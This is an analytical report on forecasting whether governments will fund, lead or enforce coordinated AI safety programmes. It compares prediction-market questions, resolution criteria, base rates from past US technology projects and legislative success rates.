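# Estimating the likelihood of government-backed coordinated AI safety programmes

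## The programmes whose likelihood is being estimated

Many plans for making advanced artificial intelligence (AI) safe depend on one or more states eventually funding safety research on a large scale, taking charge of the most powerful systems, writing binding rules for the companies that build them, or agreeing with rival states to slow down. In this report, a *coordinated safety programme* is a large effort to make advanced AI safe that one or more governments fund, lead or enforce, and that binds together several laboratories, agencies or countries. Forecasters and policy researchers have tried to estimate the probability that one will come about, but few of their published figures concern a safety programme as such. Most concern something close to it, such as a government-run AI project, a safety law or an agreement between the United States and China, and it is easy to confuse a figure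 for one of these with a figure for another.

### Why anyone wants the number

People have to plan before they know what governments will do. A foundation with a fixed budget can fund research on how a state should secure and supervise its own AI project, or on how competing companies could hold one another to safety standards. Which grant is better depends on which situation arises. A laboratory that expects inspectors will keep different records, and probably hire different people, from one that expects to settle safety questions with its competitors.

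Much of this planning already goes on without a stated probability. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a workshop in which forecasters and policy experts estimated the chance that the US government will lead the development of advanced AI. It observes that policy researchers are making "implicit bets" on this, since several have written recommendations for a government-led project on the assumption that one is quite plausible. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes seven safeguards for such a project, including rules for an emergency pause and a board with legal authority to refuse the training of new models. The paper takes no position on whether the project will happen and argues that it deserves analysis if it is plausible. That is reasonable, but "plausible" can cover anything from 3% to 60%, and the two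 ends of that range justify very different amounts of work. The workshop's organisers make the same complaint about "likely" and "unlikely", because different readers take each word to mean very different probabilities.

They also worry about confident claims in either direction. If enough people announce that an American project is imminent, other countries may start their own.

### Four events that go by similar names

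A government could pay for safety research. Samuel Hammond made the best-known proposal of this kind in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). Hammond wanted the US government to compel the leading AI companies to work together on safety research and shared protocols, and to move the riskiest training runs into government-owned data centres disconnected from outside networks. Ordinary commercial work would continue, but companies building models somewhat beyond the current best would have to disclose their plans and accept outside audits. Hammond compared the $24 billion cost (in today's dollars) of the wartime atomic bomb project with an upper estimate of $200 million for training GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and thought that several billion would buy training runs far beyond anything a company would find worth paying for.

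That last point complicates the label, because Hammond wanted the government to build these more powerful models itself. They would include models it had reason to think dangerous, so that it could learn about their failures years before the market produced them. Much of the proposal is therefore a *government-led project*, in which a government decides when AI development starts and stops and acquires the resulting system, whether or not the aim is safety.

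The US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a different version. All twelve members approved the *2024 Report to Congress Executive Summary and Recommendations* (2024), whose first key recommendation is a "Manhattan Project-like program" for racing to and acquiring artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses people at every cognitive task. Congress would fund multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary would give their supplies a top priority rating. The recommendation does not mention safety, and it is vague about how much control the government would have. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that the work would have to run through contracts with AI companies and that the Commission had more or less left the method to the executive branch. Those contracts could let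 the government order training to stop or only buy the finished model, and only the first would make the project government-led in the sense above. Within eighteen months, different authors had used "a Manhattan Project for AI" to mean both a safety effort and a race.

A binding national law can constrain companies without the state building or funding anything. *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed ten gaps in the country's safeguards. According to the Society for Computers and Law's summary, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the MPs want a new regulator with legal powers to pause high-risk training, block a model's release and suspend services already running. From 2023 to January 2025 the United States had a much weaker federal measure, an executive order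 that obliged companies training very large models to share safety test results with the government. Hastings-Woodhouse describes it as the only binding federal rule aimed specifically at frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. A forecaster who estimates the probability that a rule will exist by some date may want to estimate separately how likely it is to survive.

International agreements vary most in strength. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to conclude a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out the four guardrails it would contain: human control over AI systems, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI serves good ends. None of these would slow AI developers down, whereas Plan A, the AI Futures Project's 2026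 proposal for a verified US–China agreement, would. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, go further and recommend a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI, possibly for decades, until researchers have good grounds for thinking they can resume without catastrophe.

### How the outcomes differ

Barnett and Scher work on technical governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley that thinks the current course of AI development will probably lead to human extinction. They describe four scenarios for how states respond to advanced AI and rate each on four dangers. One of these is "lock-in", their word for a bad political order that becomes permanent, such as a stable global dictatorship.

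| Scenario | What governments do | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light-Touch | Leave development to companies, with little intervention | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| US National Project | The US races to build advanced AI and to control it worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Threat of Sabotage | Rival powers threaten to disrupt each other's projects, which slows them all | Mid | Low | High | Mid |
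| Off Switch and Halt | States build the means to stop dangerous AI work, then stop it together | Low | Low | Low | Mid |

The ratings are the judgement of two authors who openly favour the halt, so the table is better evidence of how much the outcomes differ than of how dangerous each one is. Even if every "High" were halved, the Commission's project and a negotiated halt would still be at opposite ends of the range, yet both would count as "governments finally taking AI seriously". An estimate that heavy government involvement is 40% likely is therefore not reassuring by itself, because it may be the probability of an arms race.

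The scenarios do not match the four events one-to-one. A research programme could run for years under Light-Touch without changing who makes the decisions. A national law might do little more than require better security from the companies, which Barnett and Scher would still call Light-Touch. Or it might set up a regulator able to stop a training run, which would be a domestic part of what they call an Off Switch, the technical, legal and institutional machinery for halting AI work on demand. Threat of Sabotage corresponds to no programme. In that scenario, AI development slows because each side fears the other, perhaps without anybody signing anything, so it would count as a "slowdown" in a forecasting question but not as an "agreement".

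One scenario can also turn into another. Barnett and Scher expect Light-Touch to be likely in the short term but untenable once private companies hold systems that matter to national security, and they discuss how a national project might be steered towards a halt after it has begun. An international agreement could therefore be improbable next year but much more probable within a decade. Writing in May 2025, they judged that the consensus and political will for a halt did not exist, so they mainly ask for the Off Switch. A government could support building the Off Switch without having decided to use it.

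### What exists in December 2026

Britain's AI Security Institute, which dates from November 2023, is the largest public body in this field. It tests the most powerful models before companies release them. Mint's *AI oversight* gives its annual budget as about £66 million and calls it the best-funded agency of its type in the world. In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million, as part of a security package that techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) puts at more than £415 million. Most of the package goes elsewhere, with £165 million for biosecurity, £70 million for a centre for finding software vulnerabilities and £60 million for cyber defence. That money helps protect the country from people misusing AI, but funds little research on making the systems themselves safe.

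Despite its funding, the institute cannot make a company hand over a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that it relies on the goodwill of the laboratories. The committee of MPs lists ten gaps, including the lack of a right of access and of a power to stop dangerous work. Ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up bodies of the same kind.

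The American counterpart is far smaller. It belongs to the Commerce Department and recently took the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*) that it gets $10 million a year, has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. Its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which some critics see as a threat to its independence and others as a possible way to get more money. A House committee has advanced a bill to establish the centre in law.

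Federal policy is otherwise voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 set up a classified test of models' hacking abilities. Developers who take part are asked to give the government up to 30 days' access to models that cross the threshold before selected partners receive them, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). In late September President Trump and the heads of AI companies signed an accord that Trump called morally binding. The companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and an independent committee to oversee the teams doing the checking. They want to convene the committee by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). The administration has not said how it will monitor any of this. It has also created a Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence,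 but the force's stated purpose is to keep the United States ahead.

Public grants for outside researchers are small too. In March 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced the British institute's first grant fund in *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*. The fund held £5 million and paid up to £200,000 per project. Researchers anywhere in the world could apply, though a single government ran the fund.

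These arrangements meet part of the definition of a coordinated safety programme. Governments fund testing, and the American accord brings several laboratories under one set of promises. But the arrangements are too small and lack compulsion. Hammond's benchmark of $24 billion is 2,400 times the American centre's yearly allocation, and neither the British institute nor the American accord gives a public official the power to stop a training run. An extra grant or another voluntary pledge would not close these gaps. Even so, the answer to a carelessly worded question, such as whether a government will "fund a major AI safety effort", might already be yes.

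### What a probability means for something that happens once

A probability that Congress will pass a law, or that two presidents will sign a treaty, expresses how strongly the forecaster expects the event, given what they know. An estate agent makes the same kind of statement when she tells a couple, based on what she knows about the buyers, that the sale of their house has an 80% chance of going through by the end of July. Nobody can repeat the sale a hundred times and count the successes, but her estimate is useful because the couple have to decide now whether to book a removal van. If the buyers pull out, that alone does not prove her wrong, since she gave failure one chance in five.

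An agent's record of sales can show that her probabilities are wrong. *Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If she is well calibrated, about eight in ten of the sales she gave an 80% chance should have gone through. She has hundreds of sales to check. Anyone forecasting a coordinated safety programme has almost no cases to check, so evidence of their skill has to come from their forecasts on other subjects.

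Before she knew anything about these buyers, the agent could have started with the share of accepted offers in the town that end in a completed sale. That share is a *base rate*, the frequency of an outcome in a set of similar past cases, and the set is the *reference class*. In an online discussion of the Commission's proposal, *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024), one reader asked how likely such recommendations usually are to be implemented. Answering with a base rate requires first choosing a reference class, which could be everything this Commission has ever recommended, every call for a crash programme in science, or something in between.

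A *conditional probability* is the probability of one event given that another has happened. The agent might say 95% if the buyers' mortgage comes through. Participants in the 2025 workshop gave a 46% chance that the military or the intelligence agencies would control a government-led project, assuming that such a project builds the first AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold. The chance that both happen is lower, because the 46% must be multiplied by the chance that a government-led project builds that system first. Someone who puts that chance at one in three gets about 15%.

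## Wording the question so that it can be settled

Forecasts from 2026 about governments taking on AI development range from 11% to 77%. Metaculus, a website that pools volunteers' forecasts, gives an 11% chance that the first AGI will come out of a government project. Manifold's *US or China has created a public AI "Manhattan Project"*, a market where people bet play money, gives a 77% chance that one of those two countries will put $10 billion into a single AI project by 2030. These forecasts are about different events, so someone could believe both. The *resolution criteria*, the written rules that decide whether a forecast event has happened, are worth reading before comparing such numbers. All the existing questions below are *proxy questions*, about events related to a coordinated safety programme but easier to define.

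### Who controls the project and who gets the model

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, wrote an unusually careful definition for its 2025 workshop of *AIR-10*, an AI system that makes leading research teams ten times faster at improving algorithms and inventing new architectures. Participants had to assume that AIR-10 first appears in the United States by the end of 2035, then estimate the chance that a US government-led project builds and acquires it. In principle, an experiment could test whether a system qualifies as AIR-10. Some teams would work for ten weeks without any AI from after 2022, others would work for one week with the new system, and judges who did not know which was which would compare the results. Because nobody may ever run that experiment, in practice a panel of AI experts who know the system would decide.

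*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* counts a project as government-led if the government controls the timing of development and acquires the system. Formal authority to start and stop development satisfies the first condition, even if officials don't choose the training data. The second can be met even if the company keeps a copy of the system, as long as the government can use its own copy as it sees fit.

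The organisers describe two cases that come close but would not count. In one, the White House gets a daily report on a company's training run and the president can halt it over safety or security failures, but never does, and the company releases the model itself. This fails because the government has acquired nothing. In the other, a law requires companies to hand over a copy of any model with, for example, military importance, but officials have no say during training. Buying AIR-10 once it exists would not count either, nor would building something more powerful after a company has already built AIR-10.

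Giving the president a daily report could prevent a disaster but would still settle the IAPS question as "no", while a Pentagon contract to build AIR-10 as fast as possible would settle it as "yes". The organisers set strict criteria because they thought that risks arise in both development and deployment, and they wanted a government with influence over both. They also needed a yes-or-no event, because people struggle to put a probability on a sliding scale. But the workshop's 34% doesn't show how likely safety oversight is. Metaculus' *Will the United States government have formal veto power on the deployment* (2025) comes closer to that. In June 2025, its 18 forecasters put the chance at 10%, with a deadline at the start of 2028.

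The IAPS study contrasts its own work with a Metaculus forecast of just 13% that a "government project" develops transformative AI, which usually means AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. The figure seems to come from Metaculus' *What type of research group will develop the first transformative AI?* (2023), where "Government" stood at 15% and "For-profit" at 76% in July 2025. Metaculus listed 104 forecasters on the question by June 2026. Unlike the workshop's question, the Metaculus question counts any country's government, stays open until 2100, and doesn't require forecasters to assume that the system appears in the United States by 2035.

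The largest difference may be how contractors' work is classified. If the Pentagon hired one AI company, controlled the schedule and took the model, IAPS would count the project as government-led, but a Metaculus forecaster could reasonably file it under "For-profit". Of the workshop's 34 percentage points, 26 went to arrangements in which private laboratories might do the work, and 8 to projects that finish inside a single government laboratory. The workshop's answer to the Metaculus question could therefore be anywhere from 8% to 34%, depending on how contractors' work is classified, and 13% is within that range.

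Rewording a question does not always change the forecast. Metaculus' *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI* (2021) stood at 10% for "a government project" in the winter of 2024–25, with 90 forecasters, and at 11% in the second half of 2026, with 97. A related Metaculus question about "a nationalized organization" stood at 12% in December 2024, with 69 forecasters. A nationalised laboratory would presumably be part of a government project, so its figure should be lower, but gaps of a point or two between questions like these are noise.

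### Ten billion dollars or a trillion

The researcher Nicholas Carlini wrote the rule for resolving Manifold's market. It covers any government investment of $10 billion or more in a single project aimed at AI, AGI, AI safety "or other AI-related goals". Nationalising a laboratory worth more than that would count, as would forcing several smaller ones to merge, but spreading $10 billion over many academics would not. One trader remarked that $10 billion "is nothing". In April 2026 the market had seven traders and put the probability of a qualifying investment at 8% by 2026, 42% by 2027, 59% by 2028, 70% by 2029 and 77% by 2030.

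Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, describes a much larger project in *IV. The Project*, part of Situational Awareness. He predicts that the US government will end up in charge and that the leading laboratories will merge more or less voluntarily. Manifold's *"Manhattan Project" for AGI before 2029?* turns parts of that prediction into three conditions, all of which must be met. At least 200 core researchers must move to a secure site, the project must be mainly a national security project, and it must spend a trillion dollars on computing before the market closes. The merger is not one of the conditions, although it is the part of the prediction most likely to satisfy Carlini's rule.

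The price was 40% among 38 traders in December 2024 and, according to a later copy of the same Manifold page, 35% among 42 traders in January 2025. The nearest figures for Carlini's question are from April 2025, when five traders on Manifold gave 54% by 2028 and 60% by 2029. Compared with Carlini's question, the first has a spending threshold a hundred times higher, adds two conditions and leaves out China, yet its probability is only about twenty points lower. The traders may have expected any government that spends ten billion to go on to spend a trillion. More likely, most of them went by the question's title and did not take the stricter criteria into account, though one did object that a trillion-dollar cluster was a very high bar to meet by 2029.

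### Signing a treaty and being party to one

Two Metaculus questions concern a US–China treaty that "controls or monitors AI development". *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* requires both countries to have signed it, while *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) requires both to be party to it.

| Wording | Date of forecast | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 | Forecasters |
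|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party to (Metaculus) | October 2024 | 20% | 30% | 37% | not shown |
| Signed (Metaculus) | January 2025 | 35% | 59% | 71% | 19 |
| Signed (Metaculus) | August–October 2025 | 26% | 40% | 50% | 26 |
| Party to (Metaculus) | August–November 2025 | 17% | 26% | 36% | about 22 |

The gap makes legal sense. A country that signs a treaty usually becomes a party only by ratifying it, which in the United States requires the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. If the forecasters had this distinction in mind, the 2025 figures imply that a treaty signed by 2030 has about a 65% chance (17 divided by 26) of being in force for both countries by the same date. That seems high, given the vote needed in the Senate.

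Wording cannot explain all of the difference between these forecasts. The first two rows are about three months apart, and between them, in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons, which Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) discusses. The "signed" forecast also fell by nine points during 2025 with no change in its wording, which is as large as the gap between the two questions for 2030 at the end of that period. Each question had only about twenty forecasters, so a few newcomers could shift a forecast by that much.

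On Metaculus' *Will any of these AI companies be nationalized before Jan 1st 2030?*, the same people forecast both "soft" and "hard" nationalisation, which avoids the problem of comparing different crowds. They gave a 75% chance of soft nationalisation of some frontier company, roughly meaning state control without ownership, and 40% for the hard kind. Only two people had answered by October 2025, so the figures are nearly worthless as a forecast, but they are a rather good illustration that changing one adjective can shift the same people's estimates by 35 points.

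The verb in the question matters more than whether the treaty must be signed. A treaty that only obliges both countries to report accidents might "monitor" AI development, so it could satisfy either question in the table without slowing anything down. The probability is lower when the treaty has to limit AGI. In June 2026, 110 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 5% chance that such a treaty would be signed before 2030, while 144 forecasters there gave a 9% chance of an "agreement" to limit frontier AI development before 2029. The second probability is higher despite the earlier deadline, presumably because an agreement can be much less formal than a treaty.

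### What the question writer has to decide

The question writer has to set a numerical threshold before anyone forecasts. Manifold's *U.S. Congress approves funding for Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* opened with the phrase "comparable to the Manhattan Project". In January 2025 its creator added that Congress must approve "$50-100 billion+", which leaves it unclear whether a $70 billion programme would count. The question traded at 5% in May 2025. Other questions have no minimum size. Kalshi, an exchange where people bet real money, has a contract on whether the US government will take operational control of "any private AI company or project" before 2030, so taking over a start-up with twelve employees would count.

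That contract stood at 40% in June 2026, with only 419 contracts traded, according to the market tracker Octagon AI. A similar Metaculus question, with 111 forecasters, was at 23% that month, but its deadline was a year earlier, at the start of 2029. If the yearly chance stays constant, an extra year raises 23% to about 30%, so the deadline explains less than half of the difference.

Deadlines are also easy to misread unless they give a full date. A Manifold question with the deadline "by 2026" was still trading in April 2026, so traders presumably took it to mean the end of that year. Metaculus settled the 2025 part of its "party to" question on 1 January 2025, so "in 2025" meant by the very start of that year.

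The country is harder to specify when a company trains its model abroad. IAPS treats a system as American if Americans make the main decisions or an American entity owns the result, wherever the data centres are. Purpose is harder still, and most writers leave it out. Carlini's rule would count both Hammond's safety project and the race to AGI that the US–China Commission recommended, if each was big enough, so the 77% combines the two.

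Announcing a project is also different from running one. Kalshi counts a public announcement as enough to settle its contracts on governments buying stakes in companies. Anthony (2020) asked forecasters for a launch date in *When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?*, and in the second half of 2026 the median answer from 91 people on Metaculus was February 2028. In the same listing, forecasters give an 11% chance that a government project will produce the first AGI, which they expect around the end of 2030. They seem to think that a government will probably start a project before AGI arrives, but that a company will build AGI first.

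A question about a government project may resolve incorrectly if the project is secret. One trader on the Manifold question about Aschenbrenner's project pointed out that such projects "tend to be secret", so any "no" would be controversial. Government spending can be just as hard to observe. *Long list of AI questions*, a catalogue of possible forecasting questions, includes one on how much the Chinese government will spend on training AI models, but marks it as unresolvable with reasonable effort, partly because China will probably not disclose the amount. Question writers can't remove this uncertainty, but they can specify what evidence counts and when the judges will stop looking for it.

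Someone also has to decide how the question resolves. Manifold's *By what year will the first AI lab be nationalized* relies on whether leading news networks or the government use the word "nationalization", which is easy to check but lets a government avoid a "yes" by choosing another word. The 2023 list *AI safety forecasting questions* suggests a "resolution council", a group that would use its judgement when no source can settle the question. This takes more work, and forecasters then have to predict the council's decision as well as the events themselves.

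### A question about a safety programme

A question about the event itself, with those choices made, could read as follows.

Will a coordinated AI safety programme be in operation at any time between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2031? The answer is yes if judges find that a single programme met four conditions at once. First, one or more national governments, or the European Union, must fund, lead or enforce it. Second, the law, treaty, contract or budget behind it must give, as a main purpose, keeping AI systems under human control or preventing them from causing mass casualties. Third, it must legally bind at least three separately owned leading laboratories, or agencies of at least two countries; voluntary pledges do not count. Fourth, either governments must have paid out at least $2 billion for that purpose within twelve months, or officials must hold a legal power, already in force,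 to stop a training run at three or more leading laboratories. Three judges, named before forecasting opens, must find by majority that public documents and press reports show all this. They decide by 31 March 2032, and later revelations do not change the answer.

The question can define a "leading laboratory", following *Long list of AI questions*, as one that has, in the past two years, done a training run within a factor of 100 of the largest ever at the time. The $2 billion threshold is a judgement call, but it is 200 times the yearly budget of the American testing centre, so an ordinary increase there would not reach it. Neither Britain's institute nor the September accord between President Trump and the AI companies currently meets the question's criteria.

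Suppose Congress passes a law on safety grounds that gives the president daily reports from every leading laboratory and the power to halt their training, but no president ever uses that power. The draft question settles as "yes", though IAPS would say "no" on the same facts. "Yes" seems right for this purpose, because the laboratories would have to plan around the power whether or not anyone used it. The answer is less clear for the British regulator that MPs have proposed, which could pause high-risk training. The judges would have to read the statute, because the answer is "no" if the law covers only training in Britain and fewer than three leading laboratories train there.

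A programme that races to build AGI but also funds safety work is harder to classify. Suppose Congress spends $20 billion a year on contracts with four leading laboratories, and the law names two main purposes, building AGI before China and keeping it under control. The contracts give officials no power to stop training. The answer would be "no" if $1 billion went to safety but "yes" if $3 billion did, even though the other $17 billion may be making the world more dangerous. Barring any programme that builds frontier models would exclude this case, but it would also exclude Hammond's plan, in which the government trains dangerous models in order to study them. Anyone who uses a forecast based on the draft should know that it can count a racing project as a safety programme.

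In the last case, the American and Chinese presidents issue a joint statement promising to keep humans in control of AI, and their safety agencies begin to meet. The answer is "no" because the statement isn't legally binding. Good Judgment Open (2025), in a question about a US–China trade deal, did count joint statements as long as both governments publicly acknowledged the agreement. The answer here would still be "no" if the two countries signed a treaty in December 2031 but its inspections and stopping powers were not due to start until the following spring. Someone who had predicted that treaty would have some reason to feel cheated, but the remedy is to ask a second question about signatures.

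## Base rates from past government projects

Nobody has yet run a coordinated AI safety programme, so a forecaster who wants a base rate has to take it from something similar. The most careful attempt so far counts how often the US government led the development of important technologies.

### From a list of cases to a percentage

To build a base rate, a forecaster chooses a reference class, lists its cases, codes each one for whether the outcome happened, and adjusts the resulting share for how the new case differs from the old ones. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, by Bill Anderson-Samways and Oscar Delaney for IAPS, applies this method to 35 American innovations, an analysis they did before their 2025 workshop. They used five reference classes because AIR-10 could belong to several.

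| Reference class | Why it might resemble AIR-10 | Source of the cases | Government-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies | Affects many industries | A 2005 economic history | 40% |
| Ambitious science and engineering | Hard to build, with an uncertain pay-off | A 2021 report on AI timelines | 63% |
| Dual-use technologies | Has both helpful and harmful uses | A 2014 policy review | 57% |
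| Megaprojects | Costs a great deal | A database of projects above 0.1% of US GDP | 78% |
| Past AI systems | Belongs to a field that private developers lead | Epoch AI's list of notable models | 23% |

The two researchers were right to take their lists from other people's work, because someone who draws up a list after forming a view tends to remember the cases that support it. They coded each innovation using their forecasting question's definition of "government-led" and left out anything that other countries had helped to develop, including electricity and the Human Genome Project. This exclusion suits a question about the US government, but it also removes international collaborations, which might be closer precedents for a treaty-based safety programme than anything left on the list.

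When the government did lead, it mostly worked through consortia and private contracts, and it never nationalised a company midway through a project. A simple average across the classes gives a government-led project a 77% chance of being under military or intelligence control, far above the 46% that participants gave for AIR-10. Anderson-Samways and Delaney had not yet done that analysis when the workshop met, so participants never saw the figure.

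All of these percentages come from small numbers of cases. For example, seven cases out of nine would give 78%, and coding one of the seven differently would lower that to 67%.

### Averaging the classes or adding up their effects

The plain average of the five shares is 52%. Participants also had an interactive tool, which gave 59% (90% interval 21% to 88%) when they weighted every class equally.

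The two figures differ because the tool uses linear regression instead of averaging the shares. The regression estimates how far each feature raises or lowers the chance of government leadership, then adds the effects for a technology that has all five features. As a rough illustration, suppose a technology with none of the features has a 50% chance. The table would then imply effects of −10, +13, +7, +28 and −27 percentage points. Their average is about +2, which gives 52%, but their sum is +11, which gives 61%. If the starting point were 45%, each effect would be 5 points higher and adding them would give 81%. The real regression is less erratic because it estimates the starting point and the effects together and allows for technologies that belong to several classes. But it has only 35 cases from which to predict an unusual combination of features, which helps explain the very wide interval.

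The choice of weights matters even more than the choice of method. The figures below are plain weighted averages of the five shares, not results from the tool.

| Weighting | Chance of government leadership |
|---|---|
| Past AI systems only | 23% |
| Half the weight on past AI systems, the rest shared equally | 41% |
| Megaprojects left out | 46% |
| All five classes equal | 52% |
| Past AI systems left out | 60% |
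| Half the weight on megaprojects, the rest shared equally | 62% |
| Megaprojects only | 78% |

Anderson-Samways and Delaney expected the government to take on the most expensive projects because it has more money than any single private actor. That reasoning now looks weak for AI. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), US public contracts and grants for AI totalled about $20.4 billion between 2013 and 2024, while US private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025 alone. If companies can pay for the project themselves, megaprojects deserve less weight than past AI systems, and the base rate is probably nearer 40% than 60%. Most of the workshop's participants raised their forecasts after seeing the data, but the group's final forecast was still lower, at 34%.

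### An earlier count that came out at 28%

An earlier study on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, reached a lower figure from overlapping material. *Will the US government control the first AGI* counts 7.7 of the 27.5 innovations that Anderson-Samways had collected from 1886 to 2023, or 28%, as under US government control. Control means the ability to make at least half of the important decisions about development and deployment. The counts include fractions because several actors developed some of the technologies together.

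The gap between the EA Forum study's 28% and the IAPS figures probably exists because the study kept technologies from other countries, each of which counts as a case without US control, while IAPS removed them. The 28% is therefore closer to the chance that the US government controls an important technology wherever it is developed, and the IAPS figures are closer to the chance that it leads one developed in the United States. The extra classes in the IAPS data do not explain the gap, because the three classes the EA Forum study covers (general-purpose, ambitious and dual-use technologies) average 53% in the IAPS table.

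The study then looks for reasons to adjust its starting figure. It finds no clear decline in government control over time, and only an uncertain fall in America's share of research spending among seven large economies, from 52% in 1961 to 39% in 2020. War and cost seem to matter more:

- During the world wars and the Cold War, the government controlled 35% of the innovations, compared with 19% in other years.
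- It controlled 38% of the projects that would cost more than a billion dollars in today's economy, and 24% of the cheaper ones.

Giving the expensive cases three times as much weight raises the overall rate from 28% to 31%. A separate calculation gives 30% if the United States and China are in a cold war for the next ten years, and 20% if those years are peaceful. Applying both adjustments in full would be a mistake, because governments paid for much of the costliest research because of war. The cost effect also depends on a single project. Three of the eight expensive projects were government-controlled, and if only two had been, their rate would have been 25%, almost the same as for cheap projects.

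One reader objected that the study applied the label of government control too loosely. It codes the aeroplane as free of government control, although Boeing and Lockheed were building aircraft for the government during the Second World War. It does the same for the decoding of the human genome, which the US government largely funded. The study's author replied that the Wright brothers had no government affiliation, and that the labels were a reasonable approximation on average. The reader answered that, by the same logic, AI can never come under government control, because academics invented neural networks decades ago with little government involvement.

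The reader's argument is stronger because the early research behind AGI is already done. A useful comparison would therefore classify each technology at its last and most expensive stage before success. For the aeroplane, that might mean developing the first aircraft that could change the outcome of a war.

### Electricity, computing and the atomic bomb

Some critics of Aschenbrenner's prediction reject the comparison with the Manhattan Project because they see nuclear weapons as an exception. Tank and missile factories need electricity, yet private companies built much of the supply and the US government remains one customer among many. Steel and jet engines have a similar history. Governments can leave most of the supply chain open and guard only the last few steps, because a rival with plenty of electricity still can't build a stealth bomber without the blueprints. If AGI turns out to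 be a general input that thousands of businesses combine with their own data and tools, the government may need to protect only its own applications.

Electricity is missing from the IAPS data, and adding it as a private case would lower the 40% figure for general-purpose technologies by several points. Computing is a weaker example for these critics. The US Army paid the University of Pennsylvania to build ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, and private companies took over most of the later development. Computing can therefore count as government-led or private, depending on which stage the researcher codes.

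The analogy with electricity also fails on national security, because a thief who copies a trained model has most of the finished product, while nobody can steal an electricity industry by copying a file. Training the largest models also takes enormous data centres, which a government can find and control much as it can a uranium enrichment plant. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* argues that current laws seem adequate for taking control of AGI as a military technology, and that officials could begin with informal monitoring and tighten it as AGI approaches. Hastings-Woodhouse likewise treats the state's absence from AI development as a departure from the past, whereas the electricity analogy implies that it is normal.

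On balance, the analogies support a moderate chance of government control, perhaps more often through contracts and supervision than through a secret laboratory. They are much less helpful for estimating the chance of a coordinated safety programme, since a government that takes over AGI for its military value may make such a programme less likely.

### Counting proposals instead of inventions

These datasets include only technologies that exist. That suits the IAPS question, because participants had to assume that somebody builds AIR-10, but a safety programme may never begin, so its base rate should also count proposed projects that never started. Suppose that governments led 20 of 35 inventions, and that people also proposed 100 government projects that never started. The base rate from the inventions would be 57%, but only 20 of the 120 proposed government projects, or 17%, would have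 gone ahead. The datasets also cover the creation of powerful technologies, which governments often want for their own sake, rather than efforts to make a technology safer.

Bills in Congress are one set of proposals for which failures are fully recorded. The totals in LegiScan's *US Congress Legislature* add up to 113,248 measures introduced between 2009 and 2024, of which Congress completed 2,539, or 2.2%. The rate fell from 2.8% in 2009–10 to 1.4% in 2023–24. Axios' *The 118th Congress passed the fewest bills in decades* (2024) describes that Congress as by far the least productive since at least the 1980s, so the 2023–24 rate alone would be too pessimistic a starting point.

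Even 2.2% is too low, because many bills become law inside other bills. *More Effective Than We Thought*, by Casas Salleras, Denny and Wilkerson, calls these "hitchhikers". Their LegBranch article, *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made*, says hitchhikers make up about half of the bills that become law, which would roughly double the rate to 4.5%. More recent research from the Center for Effective Lawmaking finds that more bills now pass inside other measures than on their own.

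A failed bill's proposals can also become law through a later bill. LegBranch recounts how a Senate committee ignored a car safety bill by Abraham Ribicoff, a junior member. Early the next year its chairman, Warren Magnuson, put much of the same language into his own bill, which became the federal traffic safety law of 1966. A count of bills would show one failure and one success, but a forecast of federal car safety regulation would have been correct. If twenty AI safety bills each had an independent 2% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be 33%. But they would all face the same party leaders and president, so the true figure is lower.

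State legislatures pass a larger share of their AI bills. MultiState.ai's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counts 99 new laws from 634 bills in 2024 (16%) and 144 from 1,208 in 2025 (12%). These rates cover every kind of AI law, and a state law alone would not usually bring several leading laboratories into one programme.

A president can also start a large project without a new law. In November 2025 an executive order launched the Genesis Mission, a project led by the Department of Energy to speed up scientific discovery with AI. Stanford HAI notes that its ambition has been compared to that of the Manhattan Project. The Genesis Mission's purpose is not safety, but a forecaster who looked only at bills would have missed it.

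Recommendations from official commissions are more like the proposals for an AI project, and they succeed more often. *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma, 2025) tracks the 82 recommendations made in March 2020 by the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress set up to devise a cyber defence strategy. The share in force was 22% in 2021 and rose every year to 48% in 2024, then fell to 35% in 2025, a net loss of about ten recommendations. In one case, the Biden administration re-established a centre for intelligence on cyber threats, and the Trump administration announced its closure in August 2025.

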